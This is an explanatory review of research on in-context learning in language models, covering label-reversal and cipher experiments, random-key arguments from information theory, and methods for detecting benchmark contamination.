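# Can a language model learn from its prompt what was not in its training data?

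## What a model can take from its prompt, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, selects a token, appends it and repeats the step. It does this with a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and with which much of the research on this subject begins, has 175 billion weights. Training sets their values. In the first phase, called pretraining, the network processes an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. Developers usually add shorter phases afterwards, for instance on instructions and conversations. Once training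 is over, the weights stay fixed, and they hold everything the model has kept from its training data.

A user then supplies a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, also known as the context. A prompt can hold a question, a set of instructions, a contract or a whole grammar book. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from material in its prompt. It does not change the model's weights, so the next user starts with the same model that training produced. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, still describes in-context learning as poorly understood. Researchers disagree about whether a model can get from its prompt something that its training data did not contain. In *CL-bench*, a collection of test tasks, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say this matters in practice because people want models to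 work from product documentation the models have never seen, or to find laws in a large set of experimental data.

### Demonstrations and invented words

Before 2020, researchers mostly adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its desired output, such as an English sentence with its French translation. The prompt ends with an input whose output the model has to supply. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Brown and colleagues called this setting few-shot, and the terms they used for a single demonstration (one-shot) and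 for an instruction without demonstrations (zero-shot) are also still in use.

Brown and colleagues made some of their tasks artificial on purpose. In one group, GPT-3 had to restore English words whose letters had been rotated or shuffled. With 100 demonstrations, it restored 38.6% of the rotated words and 40.2% of the easier anagrams, but only 15.1% of the anagrams that kept only the first and last letters in place. With one demonstration instead of 100, performance fell by half or more, and with none GPT-3 could rarely do the tasks at all. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model picks up the tasks from the prompt, since such strings are unlikely to occur in the training data, though they said they could not be certain of that.

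The smallest example in the same paper uses made-up words. The prompt began with a human-written definition of "whatpu" (a small, furry animal from Tanzania) and an example sentence using the word. It then defined another made-up word, and GPT-3 had to write the sentence. For "Gigamuru", defined as a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift", then added a remark about loving to play it at home. For the verb "to screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote that some people "screeghed at each other". The spelling is odd, but the word is recognisably a past tense, which the prompt did not contain for that verb.

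The model took from the prompt that "Gigamuru" is a musical instrument, assuming that nobody had already used the word that way on the web. Its weights supplied the English grammar and the knowledge that people play instruments, keep them at home and get them from relatives. The same split between prompt and weights appears in far harder tasks, and much of the argument is about how to describe it.

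The example is weak evidence. It consists of five sentences, which the researchers judged by reading them, though they reported generating all five in one sitting and discarding none. Some of the sentences also use very little of the definition. The prompt described a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, but GPT-3's sentence, about a father who drives one to work, would fit any car.

*WinoDict* (2022) measured how well models can use a new word defined in the prompt. It builds on Winograd puzzles, in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. WinoDict replaces the adjective that decides the answer with a made-up word and defines that word in the prompt. A model that doesn't use the definition should do no better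 than chance. Models scored well below their results on the original puzzles. They did better when the prompt gave a synonym instead of a definition, possibly because they then only had to substitute one word for another. They did worst when the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning.

### What the model brings with it

Familiar words are a problem because the model already has expectations about them from its training, called its pretraining prior. Even a nonsense word that an experimenter treats as new may be familiar to the model. Linguists have used "wug" as a stock nonsense word since a 1958 test of children's plurals, so it appears in plenty of ordinary text. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) reports on a test in which researchers used "wug" as a stand-in for a new word and asked an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 to define it from a single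 sentence. One answer was that a wug is a wug, and in some cases the model relied on what it had already absorbed about "wug" and neglected the sentence it was given.

A common way to picture the meeting of prior and prompt comes from Bayesian statistics. In the account that *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives of this hypothesis, one of several about how in-context learning works, pretraining leaves the model with a broad prior over possible functions from inputs to outputs. The demonstrations act as evidence, and the model answers from the updated distribution. Writing *f* for a candidate function and *D* for the demonstrations, the update is

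$$p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\, p(f).$$

A function that training made very improbable needs many demonstrations, or very telling ones, before it outweighs a familiar rival.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split in-context learning into two abilities, and later researchers have largely kept their terms. Task recognition means using the prompt to identify a task that the model already learned in training. Suppose the demonstrations are film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative". Text of this kind is common, so the reviews and the two labels are enough to mark the task as judging sentiment, and the model can then classify a new review on the strength of its training. It may well succeed even if the demonstrations are wrong and a glowing review carries the label "negative". Pan and colleagues expressed pure task recognition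 as an equation:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the inputs in the demonstrations, the *y<sub>i</sub>* are their labels, *x*<sub>test</sub> is the new input and *y* is the model's answer. On the left the model has the input-label pairs, while on the right it has the inputs and the labels separately, with no record of which label belonged to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing has no effect on the model's answer.

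Task learning means inferring from the prompt an input-output mapping that training did not supply. For example, the labels "positive" and "negative" on the same reviews can be replaced with 0 and 1, with a coin toss deciding which digit stands for which. Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment for every prompt because they found that even digits carry a prior, with 0 biased towards "negative". No training text can determine whether 1 means "positive" in a particular prompt, so a model that ignores the example pairs can only guess. The random assignment is a simple case of a key, a randomly drawn rule that determines which answers are correct.

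Ordinary prompts with correct and meaningful labels use both abilities at once, so a good score on them is weak evidence for either. The two are also hard to separate. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *ICL CIPHERS* that the reviews in the coin-toss version are still readable English, so a model may recognise that the task concerns sentiment and then only have to learn the names of the two categories.

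### Three positions

In 2020, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks it learned in training. They described a spectrum. At one end, the demonstrations are just like those in the training data; further along, the model recognises a known task in a new format; at the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They guessed that tasks involving nonsense words and scrambled letters belong near the far end, while translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". They also described training as an outer loop, which runs over a vast number of texts and changes the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop, which runs within a single text and leaves the weights unchanged. They called the whole arrangement meta-learning and meant the term to cover recognition as well as learning.

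The dispute that followed has roughly three sides. The first holds that prompting only surfaces what the weights already hold. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that demonstrations mainly serve to locate a task among those the model has already learned. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a similar conclusion for an idealised model whose pretraining data is a mixture of hidden tasks. The second side points to tasks whose answers the weights cannot hold, for instance because someone drew the key at random after training ended. The third holds that training need only leave a latent procedure in the weights, meaning a general way of inferring and applying rules, and that the prompt supplies the content. The weights need not contain the answer as latent information, which one could recover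 from them without being told it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, hold something close to this. They regard in-context learning as an ability that training produces, but they still count it as learning when a model reads a truly novel definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly. Whether the third position is a compromise or a restatement of the first depends on what one counts as "already there". Pan and colleagues allowed that what they call task learning could turn out to be an advanced form of task recognition.

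The debate continues. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argued that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that characterising it fully requires experiments, and ran a large set of them. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that in-context learning is more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

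Four kinds of experiment test this question. Each needs some assurance that the answers were absent from the training data, which is easiest to give when the rule was chosen at random. Label experiments keep familiar inputs, such as film reviews, but reverse the category names or replace them with arbitrary ones. Cipher experiments alter the text itself with a new key. Fang and colleagues, for example, substituted words throughout a prompt, so that every "school" might become "apple", and compared the results with those from a version in which the substitutions followed no fixed pattern. Experiments with natural languages give the model a grammar book or word list for a language that barely appears on the web, such as Kalamang, from the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and ask it to translate. In experiments with invented languages and rules, the experimenters write the material themselves.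 CL-bench, for example, includes a legal system that experts invented for a fictional country, with its own precedents, and asks models to decide cases under it.

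## How to show that information was absent from training

Most developers do not publish their models' training data, and a published collection can be too large for anyone to read. A researcher who wants to show that a model learned something from its prompt therefore needs other evidence that training did not supply it. The best evidence is a random draw made after training has ended, such as a coin toss, because the weights cannot contain the result. This proves absence without access to the training data. A late publication date, an obscure source or a fruitless search of the training data only makes absence probable, and it is often hard to say how probable.

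### Dates, obscure sources and searches

Researchers often test a model on material that appeared after its training cutoff, the date when its developer says it stopped collecting text. Musawi and Lu (2025) objected in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer kept training a commercial model after that date, or on what data. New publications also repeat old content. For example, an exam question from last month may have the same solution as one from ten years ago.

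A model may already know something about the subject of an obscure source. If the source is a grammar of a little-known language, for example, the model may know something of that language directly or through related languages. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) call this "opaque prior knowledge" in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, and note that even languages missing from the web are likely to share visible features with well-documented ones, through contact or common descent. Training data contains traces of Manchu, which researchers have used in tests of learning from a prompt, and it is uncertain whether Kalamang is still unseen.

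If the training data is available, researchers can search it for test items. The usual method is to look for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, that occur in both a test item and a training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a scan for shared runs of eight tokens that gives more weight to rare runs. The developers found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of their data, but they note that the scan will miss paraphrased or translated test items.

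*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such methods miss in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The researchers looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different program that does the same. A computer search found the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and another language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. The researchers then tested the filters that several developers have described. No single filter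 removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

This definition of a duplicate is broad, since it includes training items that solve a more general problem, and a large collection of code is likely to contain a way to flatten a list. But it suits the question here, because a model trained on such an item does not need to learn the solution from its prompt. The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because the search covered all the data from later training phases but only 1% of the pretraining data.

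*Excess Separability* (2026) lists further traces that can raise a score, such as the document from which someone wrote the question, or a later discussion of the test. It also describes a statistical check that works without the training data, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the test items in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order is clearly more probable, the model has trained on the file, but the check misses items that were paraphrased or that appeared one at a time in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models completed texts word for word even when an n-gram search did not find them in the training data.

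### The argument from independence

A random key avoids these difficulties because all that matters is how the key came about. Information theory makes the argument exact. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy *H*(*K*) of a key *K* is the uncertainty about it in bits, and for *N* equally likely keys it is log<sub>2</sub> *N*. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, on average. For the key and the weights *W* it is

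$$I(K;W) = H(K) - H(K \mid W),$$

where *H*(*K* | *W*) is the uncertainty about the key that remains for someone who knows every weight. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* include a proof that mutual information is never negative and that it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

If an experimenter draws the key *K* after training and without consulting the weights *W*, then *K* and *W* are independent, and their mutual information *I*(*K*;*W*) is 0. Even a perfect reading of the weights would not help anyone predict the key.

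Information about the key can then reach the model's output *Y* only through the prompt *C*, which here includes the test question. For fixed weights, the output depends on the prompt and on the random numbers with which the program selects tokens, and those have nothing to do with the key. This gives a chain:

$$K \rightarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

The data processing inequality holds for every chain of this form:

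$$I(K;Y) \le I(K;C)$$

The output can carry no more information about the key than the prompt does. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of an information theory course at Duke University, puts it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof is short. One can split the information that *C* and *Y* jointly carry about *K* in two ways:

$$I(K;C,Y) = I(K;C) + I(K;Y \mid C) = I(K;Y) + I(K;C \mid Y)$$

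The term *I*(*K*;*Y* | *C*) is zero because the output adds no information about the key once the prompt is known. The term *I*(*K*;*C* | *Y*) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. If the prompt contains no information about the key, the model can do no better than guess. Therefore, if it does reliably better than guessing over many draws, the information came from the prompt.

The experimenter must also write the prompt without consulting the weights. In an example from the MIT notes, two coins are tossed and the first is the key. If the weights happen to contain the result of the second, and the prompt reveals only whether the two match, then the prompt alone carries no information about the key, but the prompt and weights together determine it. An experimenter who tries many keys and reports only those on which the model did well creates a similar dependence between key and weights,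 and could report a perfect score for a model that guesses. The argument also assumes that the model has no other source of information. If it can search the web or open files, whatever it retrieves counts as part of the prompt.

Researchers use the same reasoning in reverse to prove that a model did train on something. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), one sound way to do this is to draw an item at random from a set of candidates and plant it in the data. If a model trained afterwards favours the planted item over the candidates that were not drawn, chance is an unlikely explanation.

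The weights still contribute. Suppose the prompt contains only an English text enciphered by replacing each letter with another according to a key. A reader can recover the original because English is predictable. Its letters carry about 1.5 bits each, whereas random letters would carry 4.7. In theory, about 28 enciphered letters are enough to leave one sensible reading, but the reader must know English, which a language model learns in training.

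### How much information a key contains

The number of possible keys determines how likely a lucky guess is. Xie notes that the best strategy without any evidence is to name the most probable value. If all *N* keys are equally likely, that guess has a 1/*N* chance of being right. If the key is an ordering of ten symbols, there are 10! (10 × 9 × … × 1) possible keys, because the first symbol can stand for any of the ten, the second for any of the remaining nine, and so on. The Caesar cipher in the table moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet.

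| Key | Possible keys | Bits | Chance of guessing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two labels are reversed | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Shift of a Caesar cipher | 25 | 4.6 | 1 in 25 |
| Permutation of 10 symbols | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Permutation of 26 letters | about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 88.4 | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A reversed label counts as one bit only if the experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to reverse it. If the experimenter always reverses the labels, the choice is not random, so the independence argument does not apply.

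A model seldom needs the whole key to answer a test question. To encipher a word of five different letters, it needs five entries of the alphabet key, and the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 7.9 million. It is far more likely to decipher a five-letter English word by luck, because it can guess a common word that fits the pattern of repeated letters. Researchers therefore sometimes have to measure the chance level instead of taking it from a table like this one.

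The prompt may also supply only part of the key. Fano's inequality, which Xie derives from the data processing inequality, then sets a minimum for the probability of error *P<sub>e</sub>*:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(K) - I(K;C) - 1}{\log_2 N}$$

A key that is a permutation of ten symbols contains 21.8 bits of information. If the prompt carries 10 of those bits, any method of recovering the full key from the prompt must fail at least 49% of the time.

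The number of possible keys also affects whether a test can distinguish task learning from task recognition. If there are only a few keys, training can cover them all. A model can easily have learned both ways of assigning two labels, and the web could contain worked examples of all 25 Caesar shifts. The prompt may then only need to select one of several mappings already in the weights, which is close to what Reynolds and McDonell meant by locating a task. Drawing the key at random proves that the selection came from the prompt, but not where the mapping came from. No training set could contain all 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> permutations of the alphabet, so a model tested on a randomly drawn permutation has to assemble the mapping from the prompt, even if each part, such as "*a* becomes *q*", is familiar.

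### What the controls rule out

If a model succeeds at a task that depends on a random key, the information about that key must have come from the prompt. Experimenters still need controls to show that the model succeeded and to identify what in the prompt made the difference.

The simplest control removes the relevant material from the prompt and leaves the question. The score should then fall to the level of guessing. If it does not, the model already knew some of the answers or could work them out from the wording of the question and the choice of answers. This control matters most when people have invented the material instead of drawing it at random, as in CL-bench, because an invented legal system, for example, will resemble real ones in places. Dou and colleagues also ran CL-bench without its context.

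A model may score low without the material even if the information was in its training data, because it may need the examples only to recognise a task it already knows. Removing the material is therefore not enough to distinguish task recognition from task learning, and the random key is also needed.

Experimenters can also remove one part of the prompt at a time. Marmonier and colleagues asked a model to translate between English and artificial languages made by enciphering French or Latin. Some prompts contained only dictionary entries, while others added either an extract from a grammar or just the parallel sentences from that extract. Differences in the scores indicate whether the model benefited from the grammar's explanations or only from its translated examples.

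Drawing a new key for every test makes it unlikely that a model will score well across many tests through luck or habit. A model that always uses 1 for "positive" scores 100% under one assignment of the labels and 0% under the other, so a single draw can be misleading. Over many draws, its average approaches 50%. The chance of guessing the right assignment 20 times in a row is about 1 in a million. A memorised answer also cannot be right under every key, because the correct answer to the same question changes with the key.

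Researchers comparing two kinds of prompt should use the same key in both, because otherwise one kind might get easier keys. Marmonier and colleagues gave each of their 1,400 test items its own random key and used that key in all 24 versions of the item. They estimate that there are hundreds of novemdecillions of possible keys (a novemdecillion is 10<sup>60</sup>), which would be a little over 200 bits if all were equally likely.

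Even with new keys, some of a model's score may come from other information in the demonstrations, such as the topic, the format and the possible answers. To measure the effect of the rule itself, experimenters compare a prompt whose changes follow a fixed key with one whose changes are just as frequent but follow no pattern, as in the two versions of Fang and colleagues' word substitutions. Topic, format and length are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain a higher score with the fixed key.

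Such a gap does not show that the model recovered the whole rule, because a few reliable substitutions may raise its score. If there is no gap, the model may have failed to find the rule, or it may have answered from the words that the key left unchanged.

### New keys for familiar tasks

A new key creates a new instance of a task, but the model may already know that type of task well. Developers now deliberately train models on such types of task. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a program that generates puzzles from 50 cryptographic schemes, with random cipher keys or substitution tables. The researchers generated 5,000 puzzles for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and kept 50 others for testing. A model trained this way has practised the type of cipher in a test puzzle, even if it has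 never seen the key.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) does the same on a larger scale, with over 100 generators for tasks in algebra, logic, games and other areas. Each generator can produce unlimited new instances. The paper presents this as a way to prevent memorisation, and it largely does for single answers. But training on some tasks also improved performance on others. When a small model with 3 billion weights was trained only on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 24% to 53%. So even when a family of tasks is missing from the training data, a model may use skills it learned from related families.

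Spiesberger and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained Olmo 3 on half of the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It did not rise on a separate set of detective puzzles, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. This comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles before training.

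A model can also be more familiar with some keys of a cipher than with others. In late 2024, Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on Caesar ciphers and stated the shift in the prompt. When the words were ordinary English and the model could reason in writing, it got 82% of the items right for a shift of 3, but 40% for a shift of 6 and 34% for a shift of 9. Musawi and Lu attributed the difference to training data, since a shift of 3 is the most common one on the web. With nonsense words, the shift of 3 lost its advantage, and the model scored between 16% and 20% on all three shifts. An experimenter who picks a well-known key by hand therefore loses much of the protection against familiarity that a random draw provides.

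A key is independent of the weights of models whose training ended before it was drawn, but once someone publishes it, later models may train on it. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on that test and have since corrected the error. Musawi and Lu recommend tests for which anyone can easily generate new items. New items restore the key's independence, but a developer can also use a published generator to produce training material.

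There is no measure of how unfamiliar a task is that compares to counting the bits in a key. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) proposes a geometric definition. It represents the training data as points and takes their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. What lies outside the hull depends on how text is converted into points, and the paper allows more than one way to do this. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), people could only estimate whether a task was likely to appear in existing tests or training data. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) calls measuring the novelty of solutions an open problem and treats human judgement as the most reliable signal, though too laborious for large samples.

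## Learning arbitrary and reversed labels from examples

An experimenter can test whether a model uses the labels in its prompt by changing only the labels. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The experimenter can change these labels in three ways. Random labels come from a separate coin toss for each review, so no rule connects reviews with labels. Reversed labels are always wrong, so every positive review is labelled "negative". Meaningless symbols, such as "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones, keep the rule but remove the words that the model associates with it.

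The table shows the expected accuracy of a model that learns how to label reviews only from the prompt, and of one that relies only on its pretraining prior. Both models can tell a good review from a bad one.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label on a glowing review | Model follows the prompt | Model relies on its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | 90% | 90% |
| Random | positive or negative | 50% | 90% |
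| Reversed | negative | 10% | 90% |
| Symbols | bar | 90% | 50% |

The first three rows count an answer as correct if it matches the true label, and the last row counts "bar" as correct for a positive review. Accuracy well below 50% against the true labels indicates that a model has learned a reversed rule. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be unsure, follow the new rule for only some reviews, or give the same answer every time. The test also needs equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, because if most reviews were positive, a model that always answered "negative" would score below 50% without having learned any rule.

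### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that random labels did little harm. The study tested six language models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions. When every label was wrong, GPT-J (six billion weights) lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

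Changes to other parts of the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When the models predicted the label directly from the input, scores fell by 5 to 16 points if random English words replaced the labels. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing a model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. On this interpretation, the models were doing task recognition.

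The experiment cannot show that a model is unable to learn a mapping, because a prompt with random labels contains no consistent mapping to learn. It also reveals little about a model that is guessing anyway, and some of the smaller models did no better than chance on many of the classification datasets.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment on nine datasets with open models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. They added demonstrations until the prompt was full, and recorded both whether the model's top choice was right and the probability it gave the correct label. Whenever a model shown correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered that probability. Random labels made the largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, worse on all nine datasets.

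Accuracy can hide such a change. If the probability of the right label falls from 99% to 70%, the model's top choice is still right. Kossen and colleagues also pointed out that the harm grows with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model. Min and colleagues, however, had stopped at 16 demonstrations in most tests and used only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

### Symbols and reversed labels

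Replacing labels with symbols tests learning more directly. Pan and colleagues compared random labels with randomly assigned digits in place of the labels on 16 datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, scores stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations, so task recognition does not require a large model.

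When the labels were digits, small models gained little from further demonstrations, while large ones improved steeply. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT's 66-billion-weight model did as well with digits as with correct labels in ordinary words. Pan and colleagues took this as evidence that task learning emerges in larger models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

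In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt to test whether models would follow them over what they had learned in training. They used six datasets with two classes each, 16 examples per class and 100 test questions per dataset, and scored answers against the correct labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels in the prompt to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it had largely learned the reversed rule. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. The largest GPT-3 model dropped only to about 50%, and small models barely changed their answers.

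The experiments with random labels and digits also included that version of GPT-3. It lost little accuracy with random labels, learned to use digits as labels, and did no better than chance at following reversed labels. Random labels contradict one another, so they are weak evidence against a rule the model already knows. Digits have no strong meaning of their own, and a moderate number of consistent pairs is enough to give them one. Reversed labels also follow a consistent rule, but the pairs have to outweigh what the model learned in training about the words "positive" and "negative". Wei and colleagues found that models almost always did better with symbols than with reversed labels, and Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary letters more slowly than correct labels but faster than reversed ones.

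Kossen and colleagues also tested how completely a model can learn a reversed rule. The large models they tested followed it significantly more often than chance, but were less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels. Their certainty levelled off before the prompt was full, so more demonstrations seemed unlikely to close the gap. Adding an instruction that explained the reversal helped only at first. The researchers concluded that the prior has a lasting effect that the prompt cannot fully overcome. However, they could not test hundreds more demonstrations because prompt length was limited.

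The link between a model's size and its ability to reverse labels is less clear than the title of Wei and colleagues' paper suggests. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its newer models, and the researchers counted GPT-3's largest version as a "small" model, despite its 175 billion weights, because it behaved like the small ones. PaLM offers a cleaner comparison, since its three versions differ only in size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, a 2024 paper that repeated the test on other models, also found that reversed labels swayed larger models more easily. It describes this partly as a weakness, since wrong labels are often errors in practice and a model should not copy them.

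Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and none of its versions fell below chance with reversed labels. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues concluded that this training helps a model learn new mappings but increases its reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

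### How many demonstrations a reversal should take

Bayes' rule gives a standard for comparison. Suppose a learner considers only two rules, the ordinary one and the reversed one, and starts with odds of 1 to 999 for the reversed rule, which is a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that whoever labels the reviews makes a slip 5% of the time. A glowing review labelled "negative" then has a probability of 0.95 under the reversed rule and 0.05 under the ordinary one. The ratio of these two numbers, called the likelihood ratio, is 19, and each reversed demonstration multiplies the odds by it. After *n* demonstrations the odds are

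$$\frac{p(\text{reversed} \mid D)}{p(\text{ordinary} \mid D)} = \frac{19^{n}}{999}.$$

The learner's probability that the labels are reversed rises to about 2% after one demonstration, 27% after two, 87% after three, and 99% after four.

Real models need many more demonstrations. GPT-3's largest version was still at chance after 32 reversed ones. Each demonstration may have provided much less evidence. If chance-level accuracy means even odds, a likelihood ratio of 1.24 instead of 19 would produce this result with the original prior. A stronger prior is an unlikely explanation, because a likelihood ratio of 19 quickly overcomes even a very strong prior. With that ratio and prior odds of one to a million, five demonstrations would bring the probability of reversal to 71%. To be at even odds after 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 would have needed prior odds of about 1 to 10<sup>41</sup>.

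Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula in which later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. With *c* for the rule in the prompt, *c′* for its alternative and *N* for the number of demonstrations *x*, it reads

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

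The number γ sets the weight of the evidence, and α determines how quickly the value of each additional demonstration declines. In the worked example above, α is 0 and γ is the natural logarithm of 19. If α were 0.5, the learner would need six demonstrations instead of three to favour reversal.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on sentences from financial news, after permuting the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" so that each had a new meaning. The model learned the permuted labels, though it needed substantially more demonstrations than for the other behaviours they studied. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's behaviour was 0.96, which is good evidence that the formula captures the shape of the learning curve. The formula does not explain why a demonstration has so little weight, because the researchers fitted γ and α to the model's behaviour.

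Bayes' rule also helps explain the results with random labels. In the two-rule example, a correct label divides the odds of reversal by 19 and a wrong one multiplies them by 19, so equal numbers of each leave the odds unchanged. But among 16 random labels, ten or more are wrong in about 23% of prompts, and the learner would then be at least 99% sure of reversal. For a model with 90% accuracy, this would lower accuracy by about 18 points on average, far more than Min and colleagues observed. A learner that also considered that the labels might be random would avoid most of these mistakes.

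### Newer tests

Small models from 2024 and 2025 still have trouble with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. With no demonstrations, an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 correctly classified 90.4% of the sentences in SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. With eight reversed demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, which is close to chance. On longer film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 48.4%. The reversed labels made the model give its usual answers less often, but it did not consistently give the opposite ones.

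Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in thousands of predictions and concludes that small models cannot redefine labels from a prompt. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its reversal, which is impossible, so even a model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly would score zero. The accuracies are therefore the only useful evidence. The prompts also began by instructing the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which is a reason to keep the ordinary rule. A model whose answers sometimes followed this instruction and sometimes followed the eight contrary demonstrations was arguably responding to everything in its prompt.

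Eight demonstrations may also be too few. Bigelow and colleagues, who worked mainly with the same Llama model, used up to 128 and did get the labels to change meaning. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues as showing that prompts with many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites the same work as showing that smaller models struggle with reversal even after hundreds of demonstrations.

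*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 paper, reports more success with models of only 1 to 1.4 billion weights. Some of them, such as Mamba, are state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier word. When the researchers reversed labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" in tasks about understanding a given text, all the models improved with more demonstrations. Improvement alone does not show that a model has learned the reversal, because a model that starts out agreeing with the reversed labels 10% of the time can gain 40 points and still do no better than chance on a task with two labels.

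Fine-tuning works better than prompting when labels are arbitrary or reversed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a task where a model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. When the researchers swapped the labels "Yes" and "No", the model struggled with demonstrations alone, while fine-tuned models did significantly better. Krishna Kumar likewise suggests symbol tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks with arbitrary labels.

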